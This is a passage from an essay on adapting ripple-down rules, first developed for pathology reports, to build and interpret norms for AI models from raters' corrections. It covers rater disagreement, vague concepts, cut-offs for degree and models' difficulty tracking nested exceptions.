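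Rules that people can inspect also carried over to new questions in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026). The researchers corrected a system's answers to 299 questions about clinical trials, and the system turned the corrections into 24 small programs and 72 stored queries. On 1,201 other questions, the share of answers with every row correct rose from 67.1 to 75.8 per cent. To check that the system was not just memorising answers, the researchers repeated the test using corrections from only half the trials. Accuracy on individual values from the other half rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent.

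These were questions of fact, though, and the researchers simulated the corrections by supplying the right answers. No expert gave a reason, and the system derived the rules automatically. Neither study had raters build a set of norms from their own corrections and then compared those norms with the raters' later verdicts. Doing so would directly test whether ripple-down rules work for norms. The results with simulated experts suggest that such a test should also measure how often the same raters contradict themselves.

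### Where pathology may be a poor guide

A pathologist who builds a rule base can usually decide which rules it should contain, but a developer collects norms from many people with different values, who disagree more than a laboratory can tolerate. Richards describes a collaborative version of the method for a call centre. Several people work on the same rules, and the program refers any conflict to experts, who settle it together. After an hour's training and seven hours of work, the staff had covered about 15 per cent of the centre's 5,000 daily cases. But a call centre can find out whether a customer's problem has gone away, which helps people agree.

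Raters who disagree about values could each build a separate tree, and the developer could see what they disagree about by looking for cases on which the trees differ. In Shankar and colleagues' study, all the practitioners had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the program to ignore Nike if it appeared in a tweet as "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The wording of the criterion hid this disagreement, but a single tweet containing "#Nike" would have revealed it. Someone still has to decide whose tree the assistant follows, and ripple-down rules do not help with that.

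Pathologists can check their conclusions against facts more than raters can, but the difference is smaller than it seems. A blood test gives a hormone level, but it does not determine which comment a general practitioner should receive. In the laboratories, a comment counted as wrong when a pathologist disagreed with it. The method has always measured agreement with the expert, and it can measure agreement with a rater in the same way. But pathologists also have medical knowledge and patients' later histories to correct them, while raters have little beyond their own earlier verdicts and other people's objections. Repeated items and second opinions therefore matter more for norms than they did for thyroid tests.

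The features of a conversation are harder to list than those of a blood sample, and two conversations can differ in every sentence. Richards notes that even in pathology, many systems stopped showing experts a list of differences between cases because it was too long to review. Instead of reviewing a list, a rater could describe the relevant difference in a few words and let a language model look for that feature in later conversations.

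There is some evidence that the method can handle text. Richards cites a study in which Pham and Hoffmann used ripple-down rules to find favourable sentences about other work in scientific papers. The rules did far better than three standard learning programs, and writing them took a small fraction of the time needed to label the sentences. But such sentences probably contain more reliable cue words than a condescending reply does.

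The New South Wales slides describe a version for vaguer features, in which each concept has its own tree. In their example, a rule rejects anyone who is "too heavy", and a second tree defines "too heavy", starting with a weight above 80. A developer could define "dismissive" in the same way, starting with the reply that asked the user to rephrase "in English". According to the slides, unsuitable concepts make the work slower and the trees much larger. Language models may also apply a concept inconsistently, as Clifford and colleagues found with principles.

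Many exceptions are also a matter of degree. In DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' study, 59.6 per cent of people approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6 per cent refused one 15 miles outside it. A rule needs a cut-off somewhere between the two, and a rater who explains that "it's only slightly too far" has not said where it is. Asking raters about more distances in that range would narrow it down.

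Finally, exceptions accumulate, and language models can lose track of them. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft. The researchers asked it the other seven questions ten times each, and it was wrong every time. A month later, most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that develops a competing system, in which ordinary software applies the rules, but they reasonably point out that a developer cannot rely on a test result if the model may change without notice.

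Ripple-down rules avoid this failure, because ordinary software works through the exceptions and a language model would only have to check whether a feature is present. But nobody will read 16,000 rules before deciding whether to endorse them, whereas a constitution of ten principles fits on a page. Caputo suggests combining general principles for people to discuss with decided cases that show what the principles mean.

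The cases would also help with interpreting unclear rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers leave records of their deliberations, which courts can consult when a law is unclear, while AI constitutions have no such records. They tried two other remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules and telling interpreters how to read them both made a panel of interpreters more consistent, but interpreters can agree and still misread what the people behind a rule wanted.

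A cornerstone case is a short record of that kind. A user whom the assistant has refused could ask to see the exception it applied and the conversation that led to that exception. Someone who had accidentally taken a double dose could then explain why their own case was different without reading the other rules.
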